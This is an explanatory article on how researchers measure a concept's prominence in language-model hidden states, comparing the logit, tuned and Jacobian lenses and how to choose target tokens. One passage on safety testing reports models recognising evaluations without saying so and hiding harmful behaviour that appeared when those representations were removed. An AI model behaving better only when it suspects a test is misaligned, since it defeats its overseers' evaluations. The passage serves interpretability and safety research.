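# Measuring how strongly a concept stands out in a language model's hidden states

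## Hidden states, concepts and what can be measured

A large language model is a neural network that continues text. To produce each word, it computes long lists of numbers called hidden states. These contain information about concepts, such as a country, an animal or the possibility that a situation is staged, sometimes even when the concept never appears in the output. Measuring how strongly a concept stands out in a hidden state means turning that information into a number, so that researchers can compare the concept's strength across prompts or models.

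Two families of measures estimate how strongly a concept stands out in a hidden state. The first converts the hidden state into a ranking of the model's whole vocabulary and finds where the concept's own words rank. The second tests whether a signal rises for a given concept or instruction and stays low for others.

### From text to hidden states

Models handle text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words from a fixed vocabulary. A common word is usually a single token, while "crookedly" takes several in Anthropic's model Claude Sonnet 4.5, the last two being "ook" and "edly". At each token's position the model holds a vector, a list of perhaps several thousand numbers, and updates it in a series of steps, the layers. A layer has two parts. Attention brings in information from earlier positions, and a feed-forward network works on the current position alone. Each part adds its result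 to the vector, which *A Geometric Perspective on Next-Token Prediction in Large Language Models* (2026) puts as

$$h_\ell = h_{\ell-1} + \Delta_\ell^{\text{attention}} + \Delta_\ell^{\text{feed-forward}}$$

The hidden state $h_\ell$ is the vector in a model at one layer $\ell$ and one token position. It is also called the residual stream at that point. *Language Models Are Capable of Metacognitive Monitoring and Control* (2025) describes the stream as a communication channel shared by the model's components, since later layers can read anything an earlier layer has added.

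A model with 60 layers that processes a 100-token prompt produces 6,000 hidden states, and their content changes considerably with depth. According to *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* (Gurnee et al., 2026), a first-layer hidden state contains hardly any information beyond which token is at that position. After the last layer, one can read the model's prediction of the next token from the hidden state.

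Reading off that prediction takes two operations. The final normalisation rescales the vector to a standard size. The unembedding matrix $W_U$, a fixed table with one row of numbers per vocabulary token, then produces one score for each token, its logit:

$$\text{logit}(w) = \langle u_w, \text{norm}(h_L) \rangle$$

In this formula, $u_w$ is the row for token $w$, $h_L$ is the hidden state after the last layer, and the angle brackets stand for the inner product, which multiplies two lists entry by entry and adds up the results. If hidden states had three entries instead of thousands, and the normalised state were (2, 0, 1), a token with row (1, 0, 1) would score 3 and a token with row (0, 2, 0) would score 0. Softmax then converts the scores into probabilities without changing their order.

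### Why a direction can stand for a concept

Each row of the unembedding matrix is a direction in the space of hidden states, and the further the hidden state extends along a token's row, the higher that token scores. So at the last layer, each of these directions represents a token by construction. Normalisation changes this very little. The common root-mean-square form multiplies each entry of the hidden state by a learned constant, which one can fold into the rows, and divides every token's score by the same positive number. *Verbalizing Multi-Token Concepts in LLMs* (2026) points out that this shared divisor cannot change the ranking of tokens.

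The linear representation hypothesis is the empirical claim that directions also stand for concepts in the earlier layers. Lee, Canby and colleagues (2026), in *A Survey on the Linear Representation Hypothesis*, trace part of its appeal to a 2013 finding that, in the language models of that time, the vector for "king" minus the vector for "queen" roughly equaled "man" minus "woman". If this holds, a single direction represents gender, and adding it to the vector for "woman" gives roughly the vector for "man". Under the hypothesis, as *The Cylindrical Representation Hypothesis for Language Model Steering* (2026) states it, a concept's strength is the size of the hidden state's projection onto the concept's direction.

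The evidence that models represent concepts as directions is good for many concepts and poor for some. Researchers at Anthropic found a direction for the Golden Gate Bridge in Claude 3 Sonnet, and strengthening it steered the model's text towards the bridge. But days of the week lie on a circle in GPT-2 small and Mistral 7B, which contradicts the strong hypothesis that models represent every feature as a direction. The evidence also depends on how researchers define the concept. In a model trained on moves of the board game Othello, linear classifiers recovered whether a square held a black or a white stone with only 62 to 75% accuracy. When the researchers relabelled the same stones as "mine" and "yours", accuracy rose to 99%. Lee and colleagues conclude that a claim about linear representation only has a definite meaning for a particular model, layer, definition of the feature and dataset.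 A weak reading along some direction may therefore mean that the concept is absent or that the direction was the wrong one.

For a single word, the unembedding matrix supplies a direction ready-made. The alternative is to build one from the model's own hidden states, a concept vector. In *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models*, which first appeared in 2025, Jack Lindsey (2026) of Anthropic used a simple recipe. Give the model the prompt "Tell me about aquariums" and record the hidden state on the last token before the reply. Do the same for 100 baseline words (desks, gondolas, laughter and so on), and subtract their average:

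$$v_{\text{aquariums}} = h(\text{aquariums}) - \frac{1}{100}\sum_{b} h(b)$$

The subtraction removes what all such prompts have in common, for instance that a user has asked for information and an answer is due, but it may leave more than the intended concept. Lindsey concedes that the vectors may carry other meanings for the model. A vector for aquariums, for example, could easily also represent fish, glass or hobbies.

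A concept vector and a token's direction are also less similar than one might expect. Gurnee and colleagues built concept vectors by the same method and approximated each as a combination of 16 directions, each tied to a single vocabulary token. The combination accounted for a median of only 6 to 7% of the concept vector's variance. Measuring a concept by its tokens and by its concept vector can therefore give different results even if both measurements are sound.

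### The copying experiment

Lindsey used these vectors in an experiment that illustrates most of the choices involved in such a measurement. The model is asked to copy a sentence unrelated to the concept, such as "The old clock on the wall ticked loudly." The prompt continues with either "Think about aquariums while you write the sentence. Don't write anything else." or the same text with "Don't think" in place of "Think". The experiment draws on 50 concept words and 50 sentences.

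While the model outputs the sentence, the researcher records its hidden states on the copied tokens and computes their cosine similarity with the concept vector:

$$\cos(h, v) = \frac{\langle h, v\rangle}{\lVert h \rVert \, \lVert v \rVert}$$

Cosine similarity is 1 when the two vectors point the same way and 0 when they are at right angles. As a baseline, Lindsey also computed it for the concept vectors of unrelated control words, such as "observatories" or "pepper".

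The copied sentence is the same in both conditions, so neither its tokens nor the model's output can explain a difference in the hidden states. The difference has to come from the instruction, and on average the concept was stronger under "think". However, the word "aquariums" appears in both prompts, and attention can carry it forward to every later position. Lindsey thinks some attention heads probably do this fairly indiscriminately, so a trace of the word on the copied tokens is not very surprising. The size of the difference between the two instructions is more informative than the presence of a trace.

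Gurnee and colleagues ran a version of the experiment and measured the result as a ranking of tokens. They told Claude Sonnet 4.5 to concentrate on citrus fruits while copying the sentence "The old painting hung crookedly on the wall". At the token "ook", they applied a lens, which turns a hidden state from any layer into a score for each token in the vocabulary. The top token was "orange" across a range of layers, and "lemon" was sometimes near the top. In the last few layers, "edly", the next token in the sentence, replaced both.

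### Four questions about one signal

"The model represents aquariums" can mean at least four things, and each needs its own evidence.

The weakest claim is that the concept is decodable, meaning that a probe, a small classifier trained on hidden states, recovers it more often than chance. Prominence means that the concept's tokens rank high among all tokens in a lens readout. Selectivity can mean a contrast between two instructions (the instruction gap) or between the target concept and other concepts in the same hidden state (concept selectivity). *Language Models as Models of Language* (2024) explains that, in the literature on probes, selectivity is the probe's accuracy on the real task minus its accuracy on a control task. Use means that later computation depends on the concept, and showing this requires intervening in the hidden state and observing what changes.

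In an invented example, a model with a vocabulary of 100,000 tokens copies the sentence about the clock while instructed to think about aquariums. A researcher examines one middle layer at the token "clock".

| Question | Invented result | Answer |
|---|---|---|
| Is the concept decodable? | A probe tells aquarium prompts from prompts about other words with 97% accuracy | Yes |
| Is it prominent? | "aquarium" ranks 30th of 100,000 tokens | Yes |
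| Is the signal selective? | "bicycle" ranks 48,000th, but under "don't think about aquariums" the token "aquarium" still ranks 32nd | For the concept, yes; for the instruction, hardly |
| Does the model use it? | With the concept's direction removed, the model copies the sentence exactly as before | Not for copying |

The comparison with the second instruction suggests that mentioning aquariums in the prompt is enough to produce this rank. Someone who looked only at the rank would have concluded that the model thinks about aquariums when told to. Gurnee and colleagues found that mentioning a concept can prime it almost as strongly as an instruction to focus on it.

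A concept can be decodable without being prominent. *Learning to Read Out* (2026) reports that, during training, the open model Pythia-6.9B encodes whether a sentence's subject is singular or plural before its output reflects this. This happens because a probe can use any direction that separates the labels, while the model's choice between two answers depends only on the hidden state's component along the difference between their unembedding rows. If the information lies along some other direction, a probe can find it but the output doesn't express it.

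A model may also not need the information that a probe can decode from it. Sharma, Dawes and Raval (2026), in *Dissociating Decodability and Causal Use in Bracket-Sequence Transformers*, trained very small models to close nested brackets. A probe could recover the nesting depth from the hidden states, but removing the depth directions did not lower accuracy on the harder tasks. Blocking attention from a closing bracket to its partner lowered accuracy on distant pairs by about 97 percentage points. These models had two layers, so the size of the contrast may not carry over to large ones. Neuroscientists have long made the same distinction. Hu, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *Mechanistic Interpretability Needs a Logic of Inference*, cite work on human vision in which researchers could decode an object's category from broad parts of the visual system, but only some of those signals predicted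 how people categorised it.

A concept's prominence in the readout doesn't always match the model's use of it, and Gurnee and colleagues report mismatches in both directions. When Claude read a passage in Spanish, the token "Spanish" ranked near the top of the readout whatever the task was. Swapping its direction for that of "French" changed the answer when the model was asked which language the passage was in, but had no effect when the task was to continue the passage, which the model still did in fluent Spanish. In the other case, the model had to continue a text with lines of roughly equal width. It broke the lines in about the right place, so it must have kept track of their length, but no number appeared in the readout. When asked directly for the length of a line, it answered 46, and numbers appeared at twenty positions.

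The model uses information about the passage's language when it continues the Spanish passage, since the continuation is in Spanish. The swap shows that this task does not depend on the direction for the token "Spanish" and, like any evidence about use, it applies only to the direction and task tested.

### Why researchers measure this

One reason to measure concepts in hidden states is to see reasoning steps that a model does not write down. To complete "The number of legs on the animal that spins webs is", a model has to work out that the animal is a spider, though "spider" appears in neither the prompt nor the answer. Gurnee and colleagues found the token "spider" in the middle layers, and when they swapped its direction for that of "ant", the answer changed from 8 to 6. They also followed the calculation of (4 + 17) × 2 + 7 through the layers of Claude Opus 4.5. The number 21 reached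 the top of the ranking first, 42 reached it some layers later, and the answer, 49, reached it only in the final layers.

The other motive is to check what a model represents but does not state in its output. In *Looped Transformers under the Jacobian Lens* (2026), a model told to think of a sport without naming it wrote about the thud of a boot against a sphere, and a lens on a middle layer gave the unnamed sport a probability of 0.54. Such omissions matter more in safety testing, where a model that recognises a test may behave better than it would elsewhere, and its output need not reveal that recognition. Gurnee and colleagues sometimes found "fake" and "fictional" in the readout during safety evaluations, and removing these representations could bring out harmful behaviour that had stayed hidden. *A Model Organism for Studying Unverbalized Evaluation Awareness* (2026) examines a model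 built for studying this unstated recognition. It adds up the probability that a lens gives to groups of tokens about evaluation and about deployment, and tests how well the totals predict the model's behaviour.

### The order of the work

Measuring how strongly a concept stands out takes several steps, and early choices limit later ones. The researcher first chooses a lens, because the unembedding matrix fits the last layer and may give nonsense in the middle ones. The next choice is the target tokens, the vocabulary entries that stand for the concept. These could be "aquarium" alone, or also the plural, the capitalised form and perhaps "fish". The researcher then turns their ranks into a score that can be averaged over positions and prompts. A high score needs checking, since some tokens may rank high whatever the text is about. The researcher then compares results between instructions,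 between concepts and, with a probe, between real and arbitrary labels. Comparing models is harder because they differ in vocabulary, depth and width. Finally, to test whether the model uses what was measured, the researcher changes the hidden state and checks whether the model's behaviour changes with it.

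## Choosing a method for reading hidden states as tokens

A model applies its final normalisation and unembedding matrix only to the hidden state after the last layer. To get token scores from an earlier hidden state, a researcher has to apply them to that state, and may have to correct it first. The logit lens makes no correction. The tuned lens uses a correction trained to predict the model's output, and the Jacobian lens (J-lens) uses one computed from the model's derivatives. These lenses can rank quite different words highest for the same hidden state.

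### The logit lens

Each layer adds its result to the vector, so the last hidden state equals any earlier one plus all the later updates. If $\Delta_k$ stands for everything that layer $k$ adds, the model's output scores are

$$\text{logits} = W_U\,\text{norm}\Big(h_\ell + \sum_{k=\ell+1}^{L}\Delta_k\Big)$$

The logit lens drops the sum:

$$\text{LogitLens}(h_\ell) = W_U\,\text{norm}(h_\ell)$$

These are the scores the model would output if the remaining layers added nothing. *interpreting GPT* (nostalgebraist, 2020) introduced the method on a 48-layer version of GPT-2 with a vocabulary of 50,257 tokens. In the middle layers, the top token was often wrong but sensible. After "We train GPT-3, an aut", an intermediate layer gave "oreceptor", and later layers gave the correct "oregressive". Very early layers sometimes gave nonsense such as "Garland".

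The logit lens isn't guaranteed to work, because a network could rotate its hidden states at every layer without losing any information. The unembedding matrix would then produce gibberish everywhere except at the end. nostalgebraist suggests two reasons why GPT-2 doesn't do this. Residual connections add each layer's output to its input, which makes "no change" the easiest thing for a layer to learn, so the coordinates tend to stay the same. Weight decay, a training penalty on large weights, also favours many small changes over a few big ones. The logit lens is therefore a reasonable approximation late in the network, when only a few layers have yet to add their updates. At the fifth of 48 layers, it leaves out most of the computation.

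*Eliciting Latent Predictions from Transformers with the Tuned Lens* (Belrose, Ostrovsky et al., 2023) identifies two more specific problems with the logit lens. First, the updates from later layers may not average to zero, and a model can come to rely on their average as a constant offset, which the logit lens omits. Second, the directions in which hidden states vary change with depth ("representational drift"), so the unembedding matrix may misread an early hidden state.

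They measured the resulting bias by averaging the lens's token probabilities over a dataset and comparing them with the average of the model's real outputs. In GPT-Neo-2.7B, the KL divergence between the two (a measure of how much two probability distributions differ) was around 4 to 5 bits at most layers. By the same measure, the outputs of the smallest and largest Pythia models they compared, with 160 million and 12 billion parameters, differed by 0.0068 bits. A bias this large is a problem for a measure of prominence, because some tokens will score too high whatever the text is about. In two other models, BLOOM and OPT 125M, the lens's top token in more than half the layers was often just the input token.

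### The tuned lens

Belrose and colleagues fixed the two problems one at a time. They replaced the missing sum with a learned constant $b_\ell$, which restores the average offset, and added a learned matrix $A_\ell$, which translates the coordinates of layer $\ell$ into those of the last layer:

$$\text{TunedLens}(h_\ell) = W_U\,\text{norm}(A_\ell h_\ell + b_\ell)$$

A matrix plus a constant is an affine map, and each layer has its own. Training starts with $A_\ell$ equal to the identity matrix, which leaves vectors unchanged, and the model's own weights stay fixed throughout. The objective is to make the lens's token probabilities $p_\ell$ match the model's final output probabilities $p_{\text{final}}$ at the same position:

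$$\min_{A_\ell,\,b_\ell}\; \mathbb{E}\big[D_{\text{KL}}(p_{\text{final}} \,\|\, p_\ell)\big]$$

The tuned lens is trained to match the model's output rather than a correct label, so training does not reward it for learning facts that the model lacks. In every model family tested, it predicted the model's output with much lower error than the logit lens. It was also much less biased. Directions with a large influence on the lens also tended to have a large influence on the model's output.

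The objective causes trouble when a researcher is looking for a concept that the model computes as an intermediate step but doesn't output. Suppose the model answers "red" because it has first identified the planet in question as Mars, and suppose for simplicity that "red" and "Mars" are the only two tokens. The model's output gives "red" a probability of 0.9 and "Mars" 0.1. A lens that gives "Mars" 0.9 at a middle layer, because the model has only identified the planet so far, has a KL divergence of about 2.5 bits. A lens that predicts "red" from other clues in the hidden state, such as the fact that the question is about a colour, can reduce the divergence to zero, so training favours it.

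Gurnee and colleagues found that on prompts with unspoken intermediate steps, the tuned lens tends to "skip ahead" to the output. They also found that in the first third of Claude Sonnet 4.5's layers, the trained matrix was close to the identity, and without the constant $b_\ell$ the readout was almost the same as the logit lens's. So the tuned lens predicted the output better than the logit lens at these layers only because of $b_\ell$, which is the same for every input.

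### The Jacobian lens

The J-lens, which Gurnee and colleagues introduced in July 2026, needs no training objective. It starts from the question of what would happen to the final hidden state if an earlier one changed slightly. The answer is a matrix of derivatives, the Jacobian. Its entry in row $i$ and column $j$ is the change in entry $i$ of the final hidden state per unit of change in entry $j$ of the earlier one. Attention carries information forward, so a change at position $t$ can also affect the final hidden state at any later position $t'$. The lens averages over all of these:

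$$J_\ell = \mathbb{E}_{t,\;t' \ge t,\;\text{prompt}}\left[\frac{\partial h_{L,t'}}{\partial h_{\ell,t}}\right]$$

The average covers every position $t$ at which the change could occur, every position $t'$ from there to the end of the text, and 1,000 prompts of 128 tokens each, sampled from text similar to the pretraining data. This gives one square matrix per layer. To read a hidden state, the researcher multiplies it by the matrix and continues as usual:

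$$\text{lens}(h_\ell) = \text{softmax}(W_U\,\text{norm}(J_\ell h_\ell))$$

An invented model whose hidden states have only two entries shows the effect. The unembedding row for "spider" is (0, 1), and the row for some meaningless fragment is (1, 0). At a middle layer the model stores "spider" in the first entry, so the hidden state is (1, 0), and the later layers add twice the first entry to the second. The logit lens gives the fragment a score of 1 and "spider" a score of 0. For the J-lens,

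$$J_\ell h_\ell = \begin{pmatrix} 1 & 0 \\ 2 & 1 \end{pmatrix}\begin{pmatrix} 1 \\ 0 \end{pmatrix} = \begin{pmatrix} 1 \\ 2 \end{pmatrix}$$

so "spider" comes out ahead, and normalisation does not change the order.

If $J_\ell$ is the identity matrix $I$, then $J_\ell h_\ell = h_\ell$ and the J-lens becomes the logit lens. This also happens at the last layer, where a change to the hidden state at one position carries through one for one and doesn't affect other positions. The average is therefore $2/(S+1)$ times the identity for a prompt of $S$ tokens, and normalisation removes the constant. *JLence*, a small open-source reproduction on Qwen and Gemma models, confirmed both points numerically. Its J-lens and logit lens scores were exactly equal when the identity replaced $J_\ell$.

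At earlier layers, $J_\ell$ is a multiple of the identity, from the residual connections, plus the average effect of the later layers' updates. Only the second term makes the J-lens differ from the logit lens, but the first can obscure its effect. In the documentation for *J-Lenses for Olmo 3 7B across training*, token directions from the fully trained model and a randomly initialised one had a cosine similarity of 0.509, which fell to 0.008 after the identity's contribution was subtracted.

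Neel Nanda, who leads the language model interpretability team at Google DeepMind, explains in *A Review of Anthropic's Global Workspace Paper* why derivatives should work better than a trained map for finding intermediate concepts. Anthropic invited his review as an outside commentary on the method. A trained map predicts what the final layer will contain, so if the hidden state represents basketball, the prediction includes everything that later layers will infer from basketball. A derivative describes the effect of a change too small to set off those inferences, so it stays closer to what the hidden state already contains.

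Nanda also offers a reason to include later positions in the average. In "Michael Jordan plays the sport of", the model retrieves facts about Jordan at the token "Jordan". "Basketball" is unlikely to be the next word there, but it may well come up a few words later. In the paper's tests, variants limited to one position did only slightly better than the logit lens. Nanda takes this to mean that most of the J-lens's advantage over the logit lens comes from later positions. Gurnee and colleagues, however, describe their variants as fairly consistent with each other. Either way, restricting the average to the current position makes the lens more like the logit lens.

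The Jacobian for a single prompt reflects both the model's general tendency to say a word and how the concept is used in that text. Averaging over many unrelated prompts keeps mostly the general tendency, but the same matrix must then be used for every kind of text. As a compromise, *Reading Fine-Tuning Diffs Through Lenses* (2026) sorts each layer's hidden states into eight clusters, averages the Jacobian within each cluster and combines the eight averages with weights.

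Each row of $W_U J_\ell$ is one token's direction at layer $\ell$, called a J-lens vector. Gurnee and colleagues used these vectors to approximate concept vectors.

### One prompt, layer by layer

*J-Space* (2026), a Hugging Face tutorial, applies the logit lens and the J-lens to Gemma-3-4b, a 34-layer model, on the prompt "FACT: the animal that spins webs has". It lists the top eight tokens at layers 15 to 30. Under the logit lens, the lower layers give "been", "not" and "a", which are possible next words but are unrelated to spiders. "Spider" and "legs" appear after layer 26, and "eight" appears at layer 29.

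Under the J-lens, "Spiders" appears at layer 21 and is the top token from layer 22 to layer 24. At layer 25, the readout shifts to body parts, such as "legs" and "claws". A researcher who looked only at layer 23 would conclude that the concept was extremely prominent if they used the J-lens, but absent if they used the logit lens.

The tutorial does not include a tuned lens. Gurnee and colleagues ran all three lenses in Claude Sonnet 4.5 on a prompt of the same type, where the unspoken step is "Mars" and the answer is "red". They number layers by percentage of the model's depth, from 0 to 100.

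| Depth | Logit lens | Tuned lens | J-lens |
|---|---|---|---|
| From about 38 | Fragments such as "vah" and "valea" | "red" | "color" |
| Above about 58 | "Mars", then "red" | "red" | "Mars", then "red" |

In some layers, the tuned lens's readout does include "Mars", but below the candidates for the next token. This is still a serious problem for a measure based on rank, because "Mars" would rank poorly under the tuned lens at layers where it ranks first under both other lenses.

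The lenses differed more on less ordinary text. For the amino-acid sequence of a fluorescent protein, the J-lens's top tokens formed a coherent series of intermediate concepts, while the logit lens produced mostly noise and the tuned lens gave the next letter of the sequence. For a face drawn in keyboard characters, the tuned lens gave whitespace. Gurnee and colleagues picked these prompts to illustrate how the logit and tuned lenses fail, so the results are not evidence of how often those lenses fail.

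### Workspace layers

The J-lens doesn't give useful readouts everywhere either. In Sonnet 4.5, roughly the first third of the layers produce noise, and the last few produce the next token. The layers from about 38 to 92 are the workspace layers, where the top tokens tend to name concepts. Gurnee and colleagues located this band with several statistics, all of which change at about the same depth:

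- The J-lens's top tokens almost never include the model's next token in the early layers. The match improves slowly through the workspace layers and jumps in the last few.
- The scores start to concentrate on a small number of tokens about a third of the way through, and become less concentrated near the end.
- In the workspace layers, the same top token often recurs at neighbouring positions, as one would expect of a topic. Early and late in the network this happens about as often as it would if the positions were shuffled.

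All of these statistics use the J-lens, so the noise in the early layers might come from the lens. Gurnee and colleagues therefore ran a test that does not depend on it. In sentences such as "My sister has always wanted to visit ___", they filled the blank with a mixture of the input vectors for two countries and varied the proportions. In early layers, the hidden state moved gradually from one country to the other. From about layer 38, it stayed close to one country, then switched abruptly to the other. So the model seems to process its input differently from about that layer onwards.

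The earlier layers can still contain concepts that a lens could read. *R-lens* describes a J-lens with a modified derivative calculation, which treats some factors as constants (the divisor in normalisation, for instance) so that fewer errors accumulate on the way back through the layers. Given "The capital of the country where sushi originated is", the R-lens readout at the token "sushi" included "Japan" from layer 2, and the J-lens readout included it from layer 14. In nearly all the models tested, removing the R-lens directions for such intermediate concepts also reduced answer accuracy more than removing the J-lens directions did. The R-lens had no readout advantage in the smallest models, but its advantage grew with model size. The J-lens usually found the same concept at a later layer, so the choice of lens matters more for establishing when a concept appears than whether it does. There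 were exceptions, such as "Italy" at the token "Verona", which ranked first under the R-lens around layer 5 and below 1,000th under the J-lens. A poor J-lens rank in the first third of a model is therefore weak evidence that the concept is absent.

The numbers 38 and 92 also come from a single model. On Qwen 3.6 27B, an open model, Nanda found a similar but less tidy pattern, in which the workspace layers seemed to form two or three overlapping bands. Anyone who averages a concept's rank over another model's workspace layers has to locate those layers in that model first.

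### Comparing the lenses on six tasks

For a systematic comparison, Gurnee and colleagues assembled six sets of prompts in which the model has to work out a known concept that neither appears in the text nor is the next token. The sets cover two-step factual questions, questions in other languages, arithmetic with several operations, rhyming couplets, misspelled words and short passages that evoke an unnamed concept. *R-lens* uses similar prompts. In one of them, "We made a reservation at our favorite resturant", the hidden concept is the correct spelling of the last word, and in a passage about a woman whom strangers photograph in the grocery store, it is "fame".

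The researchers applied each lens at one token position chosen in advance. A lens recovers a concept at $k$ if the concept's token is among the top $k$ at any layer, and pass@k is the share of concepts recovered. To get one number per lens, they plotted pass@k against the logarithm of $k$ and took the area under the curve, scaled so that a lens scores 1 if it always ranks the right concept first. Because of the logarithm, moving a concept from rank 100 to rank 10 raises the score as much as moving it from rank 10 to rank 1.

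The J-lens scored highest on all six tasks. Its lead over the logit lens was modest for two-step questions and unnamed concepts, and substantial for the other four. The tuned lens came last. It recovered almost nothing from the couplets and the passages about unnamed concepts. This would be expected from its objective, because those tasks were read out at a line break and a full stop, where the likely next token gives little information about the content.

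The test counts a concept as recovered if it shows up at any layer. Nanda points out that this can give the logit lens full credit for a concept it missed for half the network, because intermediate concepts often persist into late layers, where the logit lens works well. The scores therefore probably understate how much better the J-lens is in the earlier workspace layers. On the other hand, the people who developed the J-lens also designed the test, and they used only concepts that a single token can express.

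Two further comparisons show that the best lens depends on the purpose. On the two-step questions, removing the J-lens direction for an intermediate concept disturbed the model's output about twice as much as removing the logit lens or tuned lens direction. Swapping one concept's direction for another's also changed the answer more often with the J-lens. But when Gurnee and colleagues scored the lenses on how well they predicted the model's next token, the tuned lens was best at every depth, and the J-lens was worse than even the logit lens through most of the network. They regard this as a strength of the J-lens, since they didn't design it to predict the next token. That is fair if the aim is to find intermediate concepts, in which case next-token accuracy is the wrong test for choosing a lens.

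The same paper reports that the logit lens captured much of the same structure in the workspace layers, somewhat less reliably, and was more useful than the tuned lens for inspecting internal computation. The disadvantage of using it depends on depth. Before layer 33, no two lenses agreed on the top token. Between about layers 38 and 58, the average cosine similarity between the logit lens and J-lens directions for the same token rose from near 0 to around 0.7, but the top tokens still mostly differed. From about layer 62 to 92, the logit lens and J-lens readouts converged, while the tuned lens continued to differ from both. In the last few layers, all three gave the next token.

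### Tests outside Anthropic

Working from an advance draft of the paper, Nanda and two junior researchers, Camila Blank and Agam Bhatia, repeated parts of the work on Qwen 3.6 27B. They fitted the lens on 25 prompts and left out the first four tokens of each, whose hidden states were unusually large. They also had to write new test prompts that this weaker model could handle.

The multilingual and spelling tasks replicated, but the rhyming and arithmetic tasks failed. Nanda thinks the failures plausibly reflect mistakes in the setup or the weaker model. Scores on the unnamed concepts looked poor, but he counts this task as a success because the test accepted only one correct word and related words ranked well above others. For two-step questions, swapping the intermediate concept had a weak effect, and swapping the answer directly always worked better, perhaps because pairs such as France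 and Paris were too closely related. Instructing the model to think about a concept also had an effect, which he calls a moderate success.

Nanda concludes that the J-lens is better than the logit lens and that the core claims hold. The original comparison, the partial replication and a plausible explanation give the first conclusion decent support. But his baselines include the logit lens and not the tuned lens, so the finding that the tuned lens comes last on these tasks rests on Anthropic's own test. He also expects the J-lens to miss some concepts and produce many false positives, and recommends it more for generating hypotheses than for confirming them.

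Results in smaller models are less consistent. *JLence* used a prompt about the capital of the country where the Eiffel Tower stands. In Gemma-2-9b, which has 42 layers, "Paris" reached the top of the J-lens readout by layer 25, with "France" close behind, and the top of the logit lens readout at layer 31. Here the J-lens showed the answer early, alongside the intermediate step, so it does not always show the two at different layers.

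*JLence* also counted how often each lens's top token matched the model's own next token. In the middle layers of Qwen2.5-1.5B, the logit lens did at least as well as the J-lens. In the 7B version, the J-lens matched more often, with 10.7% against 2.7% at layer 19. Anthropic found the opposite of this 7B result for next-token prediction in Sonnet 4.5, so even this ranking may vary with the model. On GPT-2, the J-lens did clearly worse than the logit lens in a test that *J Lens* reports as a failed replication.

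### Depth, cost and purpose

The choice of method hardly matters in the last few layers. *Silent Dissent* (2026), which uses both the logit lens and the J-lens to study AI agents that give in to a majority, leaves out the last layer because the two lenses are identical there and show only the model's output. The logit lens is usually good enough for a first look at the upper workspace layers. In the lower workspace layers, the J-lens is the best-supported choice, at least in large models. None of the three methods is reliable in the first third of the network.

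The logit lens requires no computation to set up. For the tuned lens, Belrose and colleagues trained each map for 250 steps on 262,144 tokens per step, about 65.5 million tokens in total. The J-lens requires one backward pass (the calculation that yields derivatives) for each entry of the hidden state on each prompt. With 10 short prompts and hidden states of 5,000 entries, that comes to 50,000 backward passes.

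Fitting the lens takes less computation than it may seem to. *JLence* took about 90 seconds to compute the matrices for a model with 1.5 billion parameters on an Apple computer, and about 13 minutes for one with 7 billion. Nanda's group fitted a lens for a Qwen model with 397 billion parameters in about an hour on eight H200 processors, using only four prompts. That is a very small sample, but Gurnee and colleagues found that 10 prompts were enough to beat both other lenses, and that increasing the number to 1,000 brought only modest improvements. Once fitted, the lens adds one matrix multiplication per layer.

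A lens is also fitted to a particular model, though Belrose and colleagues found that a tuned lens trained on the base model LLaMA 13B worked nearly as well on Vicuna 13B, a chat model derived from it. *Silent Dissent* was more cautious with the J-lens. The ready-made lens for its Gemma model came from the base version, so the researchers fitted a new one on the version trained to follow instructions and kept the ready-made lens as a secondary check.

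The tuned lens is still the natural choice for measuring how early a model's output becomes predictable. Belrose and colleagues used how its predictions change across layers to detect prompt injections (instructions hidden in a model's input), often with near-perfect accuracy. For some research questions, the tuned lens's correction makes little difference. *Surrogate Fidelity* (2026), a study of when open models can explain the behaviour of closed ones, replaced the logit lens with tuned lenses on 100 yes-or-no questions and found no significant effect on its results, though it ran this check with a single random seed.

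The J-lens is the best-supported choice for measuring the prominence of a concept that the model doesn't say, at least in the workspace layers of a large model. The logit lens is a useful second check that takes little compute. If both rank the concept high, the result does not depend on the averaged Jacobian. If only the J-lens does, the difference may come from its better reading of middle layers or from noise in the fitted matrix, and the rank alone isn't enough to determine which. In their standard form, all three lenses score only single tokens. A concept such as "photosynthesis", which takes several tokens in Claude's vocabulary, therefore has no score of its own, although Gurnee and colleagues have built lenses that score longer words and phrases but need more compute.

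## Choosing the target tokens and turning their rank into a score

A lens gives every vocabulary token a score, but a concept rarely corresponds to just one token. Tokens for the Korean language, for example, include "Korean" with and without a leading space, and the language's names in other languages. A researcher has to decide which tokens stand for the concept, which layers and positions to read, and how to turn the tokens' ranks into one number. These choices can change both the scores and the study's conclusion.

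### Spaces, word forms and shared tokens

In most tokenizers, the space before a word is part of the word's token, so " Spanish" and "Spanish" are separate vocabulary entries, each with its own row in the unembedding matrix. Mazaheri (2026), in *Gathered, Not Admitted*, measured how prominent the language of a passage is in the hidden states of several open models. On one model, the choice between the two forms changed a result from 0 out of 36 to 10 out of 36. Mazaheri's rule is to use the form the model would use to continue the text. In running text that is the form with the space, but after a line break or an opening quotation mark it is usually the one without.

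Target words have to be checked against each tokenizer. The tokenizer of Mistral-Small-3.2-24B drops the leading space, so a word is tokenized the same way with or without it. Only 7 of Mazaheri's 20 language names fit into one token in that model, compared with all 20 in four other models. Mazaheri excluded the Mistral model because the same procedure would have measured something different there. Numbers can also take more than one token. In Qwen3.6-27B, the main model of the study, no digit is a single token when a space precedes it (" 7" takes two), so a lens can't score a number as the next word of a sentence. Gurnee and colleagues followed 21, 42 and 49 through the layers of Claude Opus 4.5, which requires a vocabulary with tokens for these numbers.

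Capitalised forms, plurals and close synonyms usually belong in the target set, since they name the same concept. Words that are only associated with the concept are more doubtful. "Fish" may rank high when a model represents an aquarium, but it may also rank high in a text about a restaurant, so its rank is weak evidence that the model is representing an aquarium.

Two concepts can also share a token. *Silent Dissent* compares the ranks of countries, cities and universities, ignoring generic words such as "University" and any token that two of the compared names have in common. Many universities' names include the name of their city, so this rule can leave a university with no tokens. In one category of questions, this happened to 23% of the universities, which were dropped from the analysis.

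### Concepts that surface in another language

A concept may appear in the readout in a language that the prompt doesn't use. Wendler, Veselovsky and colleagues (2024), in *Do Llamas Work in English?*, showed this for Llama-2, a family of models whose training text was about 90% English. In one task, the model had to translate a word into Chinese. For the French "fleur", for example, the correct next token is "花". The researchers selected 139 Chinese words for which both the word and its English translation are single tokens in Llama-2's vocabulary of 32,000, which let them follow both words through the layers with the logit lens.

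Neither the English word nor the Chinese word had any noticeable probability in the first half of the network. The English word's probability rose sharply around the middle, and the Chinese word's overtook it only near the end. In the largest model, which has 80 layers, the English word dominated from layer 41 to layer 70. A researcher who had chosen only the Chinese token would have placed the concept's appearance about thirty layers too late.

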